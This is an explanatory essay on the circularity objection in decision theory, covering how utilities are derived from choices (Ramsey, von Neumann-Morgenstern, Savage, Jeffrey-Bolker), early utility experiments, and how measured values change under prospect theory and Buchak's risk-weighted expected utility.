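# Can values be supplied to a decision theory if measuring them already requires one?

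## What is the circularity objection?

Decision theory is the study of how people's beliefs and values bear on what they choose, or ought to choose. A decision theory is a rule that takes a person's beliefs and values and returns a choice, as either a recommendation or a prediction. "Values" means what the person cares about and how much, before anyone has put numbers on it.

The circularity objection concerns the source of the values supplied to a decision theory. Theorists can't measure a person's values directly, so they infer them from choices, answers to questions or reflection, and each inference seems to rely on a decision theory already. If so, nobody can supply values to a decision theory as an independent input.

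### Options, outcomes and utilities

A decision problem consists of the options open to a person, the states of the world outside the person's control, and the outcome of each option in each state. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma gives the example of choosing between a year on a boat in the Caribbean and a year at home. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy. Each outcome gets a utility, a number that represents its value to her: 200 for a year on the boat without storm damage, 20 for a year on the boat with it, and 100 for life as usual.

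Expected utility theory, the standard theory, ranks options by the sum of their outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For an option A with outcomes O₁ to Oₘ in states S₁ to Sₘ,

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ).

The boat scores 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110 and home scores 100, so the theory recommends the boat. This recommendation depends on the utilities. If the undamaged year afloat were worth 170 to her instead of 200, the boat would score 95 and the theory would recommend home.

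Utilities are closely tied to preferences, which rank one option above another. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, take a preference to be a judgement that explains a person's choices, while a view popular among economists equates it with the choices or the disposition to make them. On either view, the formula requires more than a ranking of outcomes. If one coin toss pays outcomes with utilities 2 or 4, and another pays outcomes with utilities 0 or 5, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, the 5 could just as well be 10, and then the second toss would average 5 and look better. The formula therefore requires the sizes of the gaps between outcomes relative to one another. It requires nothing more, so the zero point and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary.

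The same formula can describe choices or recommend them. Suppose a woman with Thoma's original utilities stays at home. Expected utility theory predicted that she would choose the boat, so it has failed as a description. Her choice doesn't count against it as a recommendation, and if the theory is the right standard, she has made a mistake. Thoma points out that she could meet the standard without doing any arithmetic, because a theory of which acts are rational need not be a good procedure for reaching them. The circularity objection involves both uses. In what follows, the "measuring theory" is the one that infers values from evidence, and the "advising theory" is the one that uses those values to make a recommendation.

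### The argument in steps

The objection in its full form is a reconstruction from several authors, each of whom supplies some of the steps.

1. A decision theory needs a person's values as an input.
2. Nobody observes those values directly.
3. Inferring them from evidence requires a rule that links values to that evidence.
4. Such a rule is itself a decision theory.
5. Mistakes in the rule become mistakes in the values, so the inference requires the strongest decision theory available.
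6. The values therefore cannot be ready before the strongest theory is, and nobody can hand them to it as an independent input.

The need for values as an input caused no problem while everyone agreed on what to count. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, begins the history with Pascal, who valued a gamble at its average payout in money, an amount that doesn't have to be inferred from anyone's preferences. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with the utility of total wealth, but he set it equal to the logarithm of wealth for everybody. Theorists had to find out a person's utilities only once they allowed each person a different utility function, over outcomes of any kind. Buchak doubts that people can learn their precise utilities by introspection. On her account, a representation theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 made the change workable. It proves that anyone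 whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the role of the linking rule. A person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out how far up the scale Bangkok lies, an investigator asks what chance of Cardiff would make a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok. The person answers 3/4. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. As the entry acknowledges, this calculation assumes that the person values lotteries by their expected utility. The person gave only a point of indifference, and the investigator used the rule to turn it into a utility. Suppose another person places Bangkok only halfway up the scale but dislikes gambling with holidays, and so demands a 3/4 chance of Cardiff before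 accepting the lottery. The investigator would write down 3/4 for her too, and any advice based on that figure would include the error without anyone noticing.

In a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Buchak (2009) explains that even a more careful investigator could not drop the presumption without replacing it, because an observer has no direct access to another person's mental states and needs an assumption of rationality to connect them with behaviour. According to Thoma, this connection requires that choices mostly reflect preferences, that preferences mostly obey the axioms, and that the utilities derived from the theorem match what the person actually desires. The mathematics does not guarantee this match, since a person who can be represented as maximising expected utility can also be represented in other ways. The essay *Humans can be assigned any values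 whatsoever* draws the most radical conclusion, that without strong assumptions about rationality, nothing restricts which values can be assigned to a person.

Bermúdez's book contains a closely related objection. Suppose a person's real preferences are their considered ones, which show up only when choice and verbal report agree. When the two disagree, the person has to decide which to endorse. That is a new decision problem, and solving it requires considered preferences between the two, which the person does not yet have. Buchak reports a similar circularity in the description of outcomes. John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Applying that test requires knowing which preferences are rational, which a complete decision theory was supposed to settle. So we may need a decision theory to identify the outcomes as well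 as to measure their utilities.

### Extracting preferences or writing them down

Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai argued over a practical form of the question in online comments. Nesov wrote that the most promising plan he saw was for the correct way of extracting preferences from humans to follow from decision theory. This nearly turns the circularity objection into a research programme, in which the theory comes first and the values follow from it. Nesov added that he was not confident the plan would lead anywhere.

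Dai asked why anyone should expect this to be easier than stating our preferences ourselves. Nesov gave two reasons why stating them is hard. People describe what they want in terms of their current picture of the world, so the description may be useless if that picture is wrong. Human preferences are also too detailed for anyone to write out by hand. Dai agreed that they are detailed but argued that a short statement might still be enough, because someone with the full complexity of human values might be willing to give up every other goal for a single simple one if offered the choice. Nesov asked how anyone would know that a particular simplified statement was any good.

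The same question arises for extraction. Dai asked how anyone could know that a subtle error in the theory had not corrupted the preferences a method produced. Nesov did not expect that a person would ever be able to look over the result, so the method would have to be well understood beforehand, probably on simple examples. His answer concedes a good deal to the objection, because without an independent check on the values, confidence in them depends entirely on the theory that produced them. In another comment, Nesov described giving up the idea of a single thing called preference that sums up all we care about. He had come to think that specifying what people care about requires a whole human decision problem, of which preference is just a part. If he is right, values and decision rule are hard to separate even in principle. These are working remarks, though, and he called his own account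 of the last point very sketchy.

### Meaning, evidence and advice

The objection can be a claim about what utility is, how we measure it, or what a theory can do with it once we have measured it. People who accept one of these claims often have no reason to accept the others.

As a claim about meaning, the objection holds that decision theory defines utility. Thoma uses the name constructivism for the view that utilities are only a convenient way to represent preferences. On that view, a person whose preferences break the axioms has no utilities. The lecture notes *What Are Preferences?*, which follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, suggest that researchers might do better to replace "belief" and "desire" with constructs of decision theory, because they share no settled understanding of either term. Donald Davidson extended the idea to preference itself, which he compared to length, as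 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* recounts. If a could be longer than b, and b longer than c, without a being longer than c, numbers could not measure length. Similarly, he thought, preferring a to b and b to c but not a to c undermines the meaning of "prefer". The entry answers that such preferences may still have some basic connections with choice, which seems enough to keep the word meaningful, though it does not make such preferences measurable by numbers. Even if decision theory defines utility, people may care about things before anyone applies the theory to them.

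As a claim about evidence, the objection holds that the strength of a person's desires is a real quantity that we can learn only through a decision theory. Buchak distinguishes the two readings by asking whether preferences define utility or are only a means of discovering it. If they define it, a utility function that correctly represents them cannot be wrong. A faulty rule can get utility wrong only if utility is there to be discovered, and the demand for the strongest theory depends on that risk of error.

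The claim about advice is that the theory can only recommend what the agent already prefers. Thoma explains how this applies to constructivists. Someone who obeys the axioms already maximises expected utility by acting on existing preferences, so the instruction to maximise adds nothing, and someone who violates them has no utility function to maximise. If Thoma's 200, 20 and 100 had been derived from preferences that included preferring the boat, the calculation would have returned that same preference as a recommendation. How damaging this is depends on how one reads the instruction. Buchak distinguishes "given your utility function, maximise its expectation" from "be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximise". The latter requires only coherent preferences and takes no utilities as input, so it avoids the objection, but it gives no guidance on what to want.

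### What "strongest" means

The demand for the strongest theory is ambiguous. The strongest theory could be the one that describes choices most accurately, the one best justified as a norm, or the one that applies to the most cases.

The decision theory that most accurately describes people's choices may not be the one best justified as a standard of rationality. Thoma notes that most rivals to expected utility theory began as descriptive theories, meant to predict and explain behaviour that need not be rational. Buchak finds a tension for philosophers who interpret people by assuming that they maximise expected utility. On that assumption, anyone who departs from the theory is unintelligible, yet real people seem to depart from it and we understand them well enough.

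Philosophers disagree about which decision theory is justified. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Evidential decision theory favours acts that are evidence of good outcomes, and is usually taken to recommend taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory considers only what an act brings about, and recommends taking both. An observer who sees someone leave the $1,000 behind could conclude that she wants money and reasons evidentially, or that she reasons causally and does not much want another $1,000.

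Covering more cases does not make a decision theory a more accurate account of how people choose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory covers lotteries with stated chances. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory also covers choices for which nobody has supplied a probability, such as a cook's decision whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette when it may be rotten.

A decision theory used to measure a person's values needs to describe that person accurately, while one used to give advice needs to be justified. The argument works only if a single theory is both the most accurate and the best justified, which its earlier steps do not establish.

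### Where a reply can break the argument

Critics of the objection can deny that a decision theory needs values as an input, and treat utilities as a summary of preferences the person already has. They can accept that it needs them but deny that anyone has to infer them, if a theory may simply start from values as given. They can deny that the rule linking evidence to values is a decision theory, arguing that feelings or direct judgements of strength are evidence of value without any choice to interpret. They can deny that measurement requires the strongest theory in every sense, and use one theory to measure values and another to give advice. They can deny that either the values or the rule must be ready first, if the evidence can settle both together. Or they can deny that a first measurement has to be right, if rough values and a rough theory can be used to correct each other in turn.

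## How are utilities derived from choices?

An investigator who knew how likely a person considered each outcome of a bet could work out from the bets she accepted how much she valued the prizes, and vice versa. Usually the investigator knows neither and has only the person's choices to go on. The main procedures for deriving utilities from choices get around this in different ways, but all use some form of expected utility theory as the measuring theory.

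### Ramsey's even bet

The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to separate the two unknowns, belief and value, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He mainly wanted to measure degrees of belief, and he needed a scale of value to do it. He assumed, as a law of psychology, that people choose whatever has the highest expected value for them given their own beliefs. The following example uses invented prizes to show his procedure.

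1. Find a proposition that the person does not care about in itself, such as that the next car to pass will have an even number on its plate. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral.
2. Check that she treats it as even odds. Suppose she prefers a weekend away to a book. Offer her the weekend if the number is even and the book if it is odd, or the same prizes the other way round. If she is indifferent, her degree of belief in the proposition is 1/2, since otherwise she would want the weekend to go with the likelier result.
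3. Use the even bet to compare differences in value. Suppose she is indifferent between "the weekend if even, nothing if odd" and "a dinner if even, the book if odd". Each prize counts for half, so u(weekend) + u(nothing) = u(dinner) + u(book). The weekend therefore exceeds the dinner by as much as the book exceeds nothing.
4. Build a scale. Let nothing be 0 and the book 1. If she is also indifferent between the book for certain and an even bet on the dinner or nothing, the dinner is worth 2, and the comparison in step 3 puts the weekend at 3.
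5. Turn to propositions on which she has real opinions. If she is indifferent between the dinner for certain and a bet that pays the weekend if a particular horse wins and nothing if it loses, her degree of belief b in a win satisfies 3b + 0(1 − b) = 2. So b = 2/3.

The investigator relies on the assumed law from step 2 onwards. Step 2 assumes that she chooses by belief and value alone, with no fondness for even numbers. Step 3 makes the stronger assumption that she gives two equally likely prizes equal weight. A cautious person might give the better prize in any even bet a weight of only 0.4, and the worse prize 0.6. She would still pass the test in step 2, because swapping the prizes doesn't change which one is better. But her indifference in step 3 would then mean that 0.4 × (weekend − dinner) = 0.6 × (book − nothing). The gap in value between weekend and dinner would be one and a half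 times the gap between book and nothing, yet the investigator would record the two gaps as equal. Step 5 also requires her degrees of belief in a proposition and in its negation to add up to 1, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* lists among the presuppositions of Ramsey's definitions.

Ramsey thought the law could not fit all the facts but was a useful approximation, particularly in self-conscious or professional life. He compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which was still useful although people knew it was false. On this view, a measuring theory can be good enough without being the strongest available. But its errors carry over into the utilities, and Ramsey did not estimate how large they might be. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading of his probabilities and treated them as a consistency condition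 on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility, which ties the numbers even more closely to the decision theory.

Ramsey only sketched the mathematics. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* calls his representation theorem "somewhat incomplete" and offers a new one that avoids ethically neutral propositions, because critics have often doubted the notion.

### The standard gamble

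Von Neumann and Morgenstern removed one of the unknowns by stating the probabilities. The first edition of their book discussed the measurement of utility mainly in qualitative terms, and they added the axiomatic derivation as an appendix to the second. In the usual modern form, there are four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
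- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence.** If she likes B at least as much as A, she also likes a chance p of B, and otherwise C, at least as much as the same chance p of A, and otherwise C.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if she can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

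Theorists call the earlier question about Bangkok and the holiday lottery a standard gamble, and continuity guarantees that such a question has an answer. Suppose someone is indifferent between £50 for sure and a 70% chance of £100, otherwise nothing. With u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1,

u(£50) = 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.70.

On this scale the first £50 adds 0.70 and the second only 0.30. The lottery pays £70 on average, so she is willing to give up £20 of average winnings to be certain of £50. Expected utility theory explains all of that caution by how she values money. Another decision theory might explain part of it by how she treats chances, and so assign £50 a different utility. The 0.70 also doesn't measure how much she cares in absolute terms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two people can give identical answers about every lottery even if one would be overjoyed to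 win the top prize and the other would consider it only the least bad outcome.

Independence allows the investigator to use the 0.70 in other decisions. A lottery might offer a 50% chance of £50 and otherwise nothing. Since £50 is exactly as good to her as a 70% chance of £100, independence lets us replace the £50 with that chance, which leaves a 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% chance of £100. She should therefore be indifferent between the original lottery and a straight 35% chance of £100. If she isn't, expected utility theory is wrong about her. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, Savage and the economist Milton Friedman proposed tests of this kind in 1948. Moscati adds that the axioms also require the person to take stated chances at face value, however awkward the figures, and to get no pleasure or displeasure from gambling itself.

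The French economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known case in which many people violate independence. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

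Many people prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. With u($0) = 0, preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500), and preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse. No utilities fit both choices, so an investigator who asked both questions would know something was wrong. A single standard gamble question would not reveal the problem, because any answer between 0% and 100% yields a utility.

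Completeness causes a less obvious problem. If a person has never settled how good a year abroad would be compared with a promotion, an investigator who presses her can still get a figure from a standard gamble, but she may have made up the value on the spot. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, considers the standard theory essentially correct for people who have reached a consistent judgement on everything relevant to a decision, but thinks that we rarely do.

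Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as whatever can legitimately be averaged using probabilities as weights.

### Savage's bets on states of the world

Savage set out to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and a person ranks all such acts.

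Savage derives the agent's probabilities before her utilities. If she would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows, he takes her to consider rain more likely. One of his axioms requires her to make the same choice whatever the prize. Another requires that states can be divided as finely as necessary, for instance by adding coin tosses to the description of the world, which allows her comparisons to be converted into numerical probabilities. Ten tosses of a coin that she considers fair can come out in 1,024 equally likely sequences. If she prefers betting on rain to betting on any 300 of these sequences, but prefers betting on any 301 of them to betting on rain, her probability of rain lies between 300/1,024 and 301/1,024, or about 0.29. Once every state has a probability, her acts are lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies the utilities.

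Savage's theorem gives a single probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit, but only for people who link belief and choice in the way he assumed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone indifferent between all outcomes, whom Savage's axioms exclude. She might be sure of rain and still not care which bet she held, so his definition of belief would imply that she had no opinion about the weather.

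A more serious difficulty is that the value of an outcome may depend on the state in which it occurs. Suppose a woman is indifferent between receiving £100 if she falls ill next year and receiving £100 if she stays well. By Savage's method, she considers the two equally likely. But perhaps money would be worth twice as much to her if she were ill, and she puts the chance of illness at only 1/3. Then the first bet has an expected utility of 1/3 × 2 and the second 2/3 × 1, so she is again indifferent. An act that pays x if she is ill and y if she is well scores ½u(x) + ½u(y) on the first account and ⅔u(x) + ⅔u(y) on the second. The two accounts therefore rank all bets for money on her health in the same order, and her choices cannot show which is true. Savage's probabilities are unique only given his axiom that outcomes keep their ranking in every state and the convention that each outcome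 has the same utility in every state.

The usual remedy is to describe outcomes more fully, as "£100 while ill" and "£100 while well". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that gives her "£100 while ill" in a state where she is well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with lemonade, which is better on hot days. If "I drink lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, some act must have that outcome in cold weather. It is hard to see how anyone could rank such an act, or why they should try.

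The encyclopedia describes another problem, which is close to the circularity objection. Savage's sure-thing principle, his counterpart of independence, allows a person to ignore any states in which two acts have the same outcome. This is reasonable only if her acts do not affect how likely the states are. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot treat the length of her life as a state, because smoking shortens life. The investigator must instead use states that the smoker considers independent of her choice, such as how her body tends to respond to smoke. But to pick these states, the investigator must already know some of the smoker's beliefs, which the method was supposed to derive from her preferences.

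### Jeffrey and Bolker's propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem, avoids the impossible acts. Jeffrey dropped the division into acts, states and outcomes. People have both beliefs and desires about propositions, and an act is simply a proposition that the person can make true. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways p₁, p₂ and so on in which it could come true:

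Des(p) = Des(p₁)·P(p₁ given p) + Des(p₂)·P(p₂ given p) + …

The probabilities are conditional on the act, so a smoker can include the length of her life in the description of the problem. She ranks only propositions she considers possible.

The derivation relies on decision theory mainly through two axioms. Averaging requires that if p and q cannot both be true, "p or q" is neither better than both nor worse than both. Impartiality applies when an agent finds p and q equally good. If she is also indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r" for some better proposition r, she presumably considers p and q equally probable. The axiom then requires her to remain indifferent when any other suitable proposition replaces r. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom was "there because we need it", and he justified it by the plausibility of the result he wanted to prove.

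Even so, the result is weaker than Savage's. Suppose a woman is waiting to hear about a job. On one account of her preferences, she considers an offer and a rejection equally likely, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. On another, the offer has probability 3/4 and desirability 2/3, while the rejection has probability 1/4 and desirability −2. The average desirability is 0 on both accounts. We can extend the change to everything else she ranks by multiplying the probability of each proposition by 1 + D/2, where D is its desirability on the first account, and dividing D by the same amount. Her ranking stays the same as long as every D is above −2 by some fixed margin. So we cannot tell from her preferences whether she expects an offer and dreads rejection, or thinks the odds are even and would mind rejection less.

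Such alternatives disappear only if her desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Savage excluded them by having people rank acts that move a fixed prize from one state to another, whether or not such acts are possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right to allow these alternatives, because reasonable conditions on preferences should not be enough to fix a person's beliefs. Adding conditions on which propositions she considers more likely restores uniqueness, but an investigator who does this needs evidence about her beliefs besides her preferences.

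### Utility in the laboratory

*An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951) reported the first attempt to derive a utility scale from real decisions. As Moscati recounts, Mosteller and Nogee recruited ten Harvard students and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, and offered them bets on beating a displayed poker hand with a roll of five dice. A player who accepted a bet won a stated sum or lost 5 cents. The experimenters told the players the odds, held each hand's odds fixed, and varied the prize until a player accepted the bet half the time.

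They set the utility of refusing at 0 and of losing 5 cents at −1. At the point of indifference, p × u(prize) − (1 − p) = 0, where p is the chance of winning, so the utility of the prize equals the odds against winning it. If a player was indifferent to a bet with a one-in-six chance of winning, the prize had a utility of 5, whatever sum it was. In general, the students were averse to risk and the guardsmen sought it. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that the guardsmen were willing to bet even when the odds did not give them a fair return.

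Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, objected that this procedure assumes people believe the stated odds and weigh them accordingly. Nobody in the Harvard experiment always chose the bet with the higher average payout. The players may have taken the odds at face value but not valued money in proportion to its amount. Or they may have valued money in proportion to its amount but misjudged the odds, in which case the same data can be used to calculate their subjective probabilities. Without further evidence, Davidson and his colleagues saw no reason to prefer either assumption. They also pointed out that an equation will assign numbers to prizes whether or not those numbers measure anything. If four prizes get utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, it is still an assumption that the gaps are equal until the experimenter tests the further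 choices this predicts.

Their own experiment, at Stanford in 1954, followed Ramsey. They first needed an event that people treated as having even odds. Coins did not work because most subjects preferred one side. They eventually had dice made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, and all nineteen subjects treated the two as equally likely.

Each subject received $2 to gamble with. The experimenters assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and +1 to gaining 6 cents. They then looked for the loss that made an even bet between it and a 6-cent gain just as good as losing 4 cents for certain. The utility of an even bet is the average of its two outcomes' utilities, so this loss has a utility of −3. Further bets located the sums with utilities of +3, −5 and +5. Because they varied the sums one cent at a time, they could only place each sum within a range.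 For one subject, +3 lay between 11 and 12 cents and +5 between 14 and 18 cents. Another subject needed a far larger increase to go from +3, which lay between 16 and 18 cents, to +5, which lay between 43 and 50 cents.

The experimenters then checked some of the sums by determining them again from different bets. The answers agreed for fifteen of the nineteen subjects. Of the other four, two disliked gambling with their pay, and two were tense and seemed to know they were deciding erratically. These checks matter for the circularity objection because they show that an investigator can assume a decision theory to measure utilities and still discover that the theory does not fit. The cautious person who gives the better prize in an even bet a weight of 0.4 would pass the first three of the four checks but fail the last, in which an even bet between the +5 sum and a loss of 4 cents should be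 as good as one between the +3 sum and a gain of 6 cents. However, errors accumulated from one sum to the next, and the ranges were often several cents wide, so milder caution could have gone unnoticed.

The experimenters also used the theory to correct the measurements. The bet that fixed the sum at −3 was the only one that offered a choice between a gamble and a certain result, so a subject's enjoyment of gambling would distort it. When the result of a later bet between two gambles was inconsistent with it, they shifted the sum by a cent and worked through the sequence again. They did this for a third of the subjects.

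After measuring utilities, Davidson and colleagues measured how seven of the subjects judged an event with an objective chance of 1/4. Five gave consistent results, and for four of these five the whole range of possible subjective probabilities lay below 1/4. The sample is small, but it supports their objection to taking the stated odds for granted. They also repeated the utility measurements with eight subjects, days or weeks later. Three made exactly the same choices as before. For one man, the loss with a utility of −5 moved from between 24 and 29 cents to between 8 and 14 cents. He was a foreign student, and the experimenters suspected a language difficulty.

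Moscati finds it unsurprising that the Stanford experiment supported expected utility theory. Its designers knew that people distort probabilities, struggle with complicated odds and may enjoy gambling for its own sake, and they arranged the bets to keep these factors from affecting the results. The payoffs also stayed between a loss of 35 cents and a gain of 50 cents. In a 1961 paper, Suppes himself called such studies too fragile to support the claims sometimes made for utility theory, and he asked for measurements of utility in decisions that mattered to the people making them.

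## How much do measured values change with the decision theory?

In the standard gamble described earlier, a woman was indifferent between £50 for sure and a 70% chance of £100. If £0 has a utility of 0 and £100 a utility of 1, her answer shows only that the utility of £50 equals the weight she gives to a 70% chance of the better prize. Expected utility theory sets this weight at 0.70, so the utility of £50 is 0.70. Other decision theories set the weight higher or lower, and the utility changes with it.

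### Three readings of one answer

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained part of people's caution by probability weighting, in which a chance p counts as w(p). Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used the curve

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. With this value, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5%, while a 70% chance counts as only about 53%. The curve overweights chances below about a third and underweights larger ones. If the woman follows it, u(£50) is about 0.53.

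Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory values a gamble by starting from its worst outcome and adding the possible improvements. Each improvement counts according to r, a function of the chance of doing at least that well. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one,

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

Pettigrew points out in *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) that expected utility is the special case where r(p) = p. A cautious person's r(p) is below p. If the woman's is r(p) = p², a 70% chance counts as 0.49, so u(£50) = 0.49.

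The formulas for w and r work the same way here, but they have different purposes. Tversky and Kahneman used w to describe how people choose. Buchak holds that the rule connecting beliefs and desires to preferences is partly up to the agent, just as the beliefs and desires are. A rational person may therefore have r(p) = p², so an investigator has to measure r as well as the person's beliefs and desires.

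| Measuring theory | Value of the first £50 | Value of the second £50 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability weighting, γ = 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Buchak's theory, r(p) = p² | 0.49 | 0.51 |

According to expected utility theory, the first £50 is worth more than twice as much to her as the second. According to the other two theories, she values money almost in proportion to its amount, and nearly all her caution comes from how she treats chances. A risk-seeking r would raise the figure instead. For example, r(p) = √p gives 0.84. Since r can be any curve that rises from 0 to 1, her answer alone is compatible with every utility between 0 and 1.

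### When the difference changes the advice

Suppose the woman now has to choose between £50 for sure and a 60% chance of £100. An adviser who uses expected utility theory and accepts the figure of 0.70 will recommend the sure £50, since 0.70 is more than 0.60. An adviser who uses the same theory but accepts 0.53 will recommend the gamble. The two figures lead to opposite advice whenever the chance of £100 is between 53% and 70%.

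The conflict arises only because the adviser measured her utilities with one theory and advised her with another. If the adviser uses the weighting theory for both, a 60% chance counts as 0.47, which is less than the £50's utility of 0.53. With Buchak's theory, the chance counts as 0.36 and the £50 has a utility of 0.49. Both theories must recommend the sure £50, because she has already said she needs a 70% chance before she will give it up. Whether an adviser should ever correct her utilities for bias and overrule her is a separate question.

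Measured values differ far more in a puzzle by the economist Matthew Rabin. Someone turns down an even chance of gaining $11 or losing $10, and would do so however rich she was. Under expected utility theory, this must be because an extra dollar is worth less to her the richer she is. *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017) shows that the value of an extra dollar must then fall to at most 10/11 of what it was with every $21 she gains. By the time she is $2,100 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. She would also have to refuse any even gamble in which she might lose $100, no matter how much she could win.

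Probability weighting avoids this conclusion. If an even chance of the better outcome has a weight below 10/21, or about 0.476, she will refuse the bet even if every dollar is worth the same to her. Tversky and Kahneman's curve gives an even chance a weight of 0.42. So depending on the decision theory, her refusal could mean that extra money soon becomes almost worthless to her or that it never loses value.

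She may also mind losses more than she enjoys gains. If a loss counts for more than 1.1 times as much as an equal gain, she will refuse the bet even if she doesn't weight probabilities and extra money doesn't lose value as she gets richer. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested these explanations by describing the same bet in two ways. In one version, a person who has just received a sum of money and regards it as hers can take a bet that wins her €11 more or loses her €10 of it. In the other, she chooses between that same sum for sure and a gamble that pays either €11 more or €10 less. The final amounts are identical, so expected utility theory and reference-independent probability weighting treat the two as the same choice. Only someone who judges outcomes as changes from a reference point should be more cautious in one than in the other. They concluded that reference points explain the refusals,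 and that neither probability weighting nor the declining value of extra money contributes.

The figure of 0.53 in the £50 case could be wrong too, for the same reason. The question is not worded in terms of losses, but a woman who already thinks of the sure £50 as hers might regard ending up with nothing as a loss.

### Choices that tell the theories apart

An investigator can ask the woman more questions. The table shows the scores of four further gambles under each theory, based on the utility of £50 that her first answer implies under that theory. Only scores in the same column are comparable.

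| Gamble | Expected utility, u(£50) = 0.70 | Weighting, u(£50) = 0.53 | Buchak, u(£50) = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of £50, otherwise nothing | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 30% chance of £100, otherwise nothing | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Even chance of £100 or £50 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 80% chance of £100, otherwise nothing | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Expected utility theory predicts that she will choose a 50% chance of £50 over a 30% chance of £100. The weighting theory predicts the opposite, because it gives the 50% chance a weight of 0.42 and the 30% chance a weight slightly above 0.3.

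Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² agrees with expected utility theory about this pair, and about every other choice between chances of a single prize. It scores such a gamble at p² × u, which is the square of p × √u, so a utility of 0.49 in Buchak's theory corresponds to √0.49 = 0.70 in expected utility theory. To separate the two theories, the investigator needs a gamble with more than one prize. If she can choose between an even chance of £100 or £50 and an 80% chance of £100, she will choose the 80% chance only if Buchak's theory describes her. If she prefers the 30% chance of £100 in the first pair and the 80% chance of £100 in the second, all three accounts are wrong.

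The Allais choices described earlier work in the same way. Expected utility theory can't fit both preferences, whatever the utilities, but Tversky and Kahneman's curve fits them even if the value of money equals its amount. In hundreds of dollars, L2 scores 24. L1 pays at least $2,400 with a 99% chance and the extra $100 with a 33% chance, so it scores w(0.99) × 24 + w(0.33) × 1, or about 22.2. L3 scores w(0.33) × 25, or 8.4, and L4 scores w(0.34) × 24, or 8.1. The curve therefore predicts L2 over L1 and L3 over L4, which is what many people choose. Ahmed remarks in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that this mismatch between expected utility theory and practice may not matter if the theory is a norm, but it does matter to anyone who uses the theory to measure the values of people who choose this way.

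With enough choices of this sort, an investigator can work out r and u together. Buchak proved a representation theorem for her theory, and according to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discussion of *Risk and Rationality*, anyone who obeys the theorem's axioms has a single probability function, a single risk function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Further choices can therefore resolve the uncertainty about the £50 answer, provided the investigator is right to use Buchak's rule.

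The theorem cannot establish that she is right. In *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), Pettigrew calls it a mistake to expect to learn from representation theorems which rule a person follows, because each theorem presupposes a rule for combining beliefs and desires. Pettigrew argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015) that expected utility theory can be made to fit every set of preferences that Buchak's theory fits.

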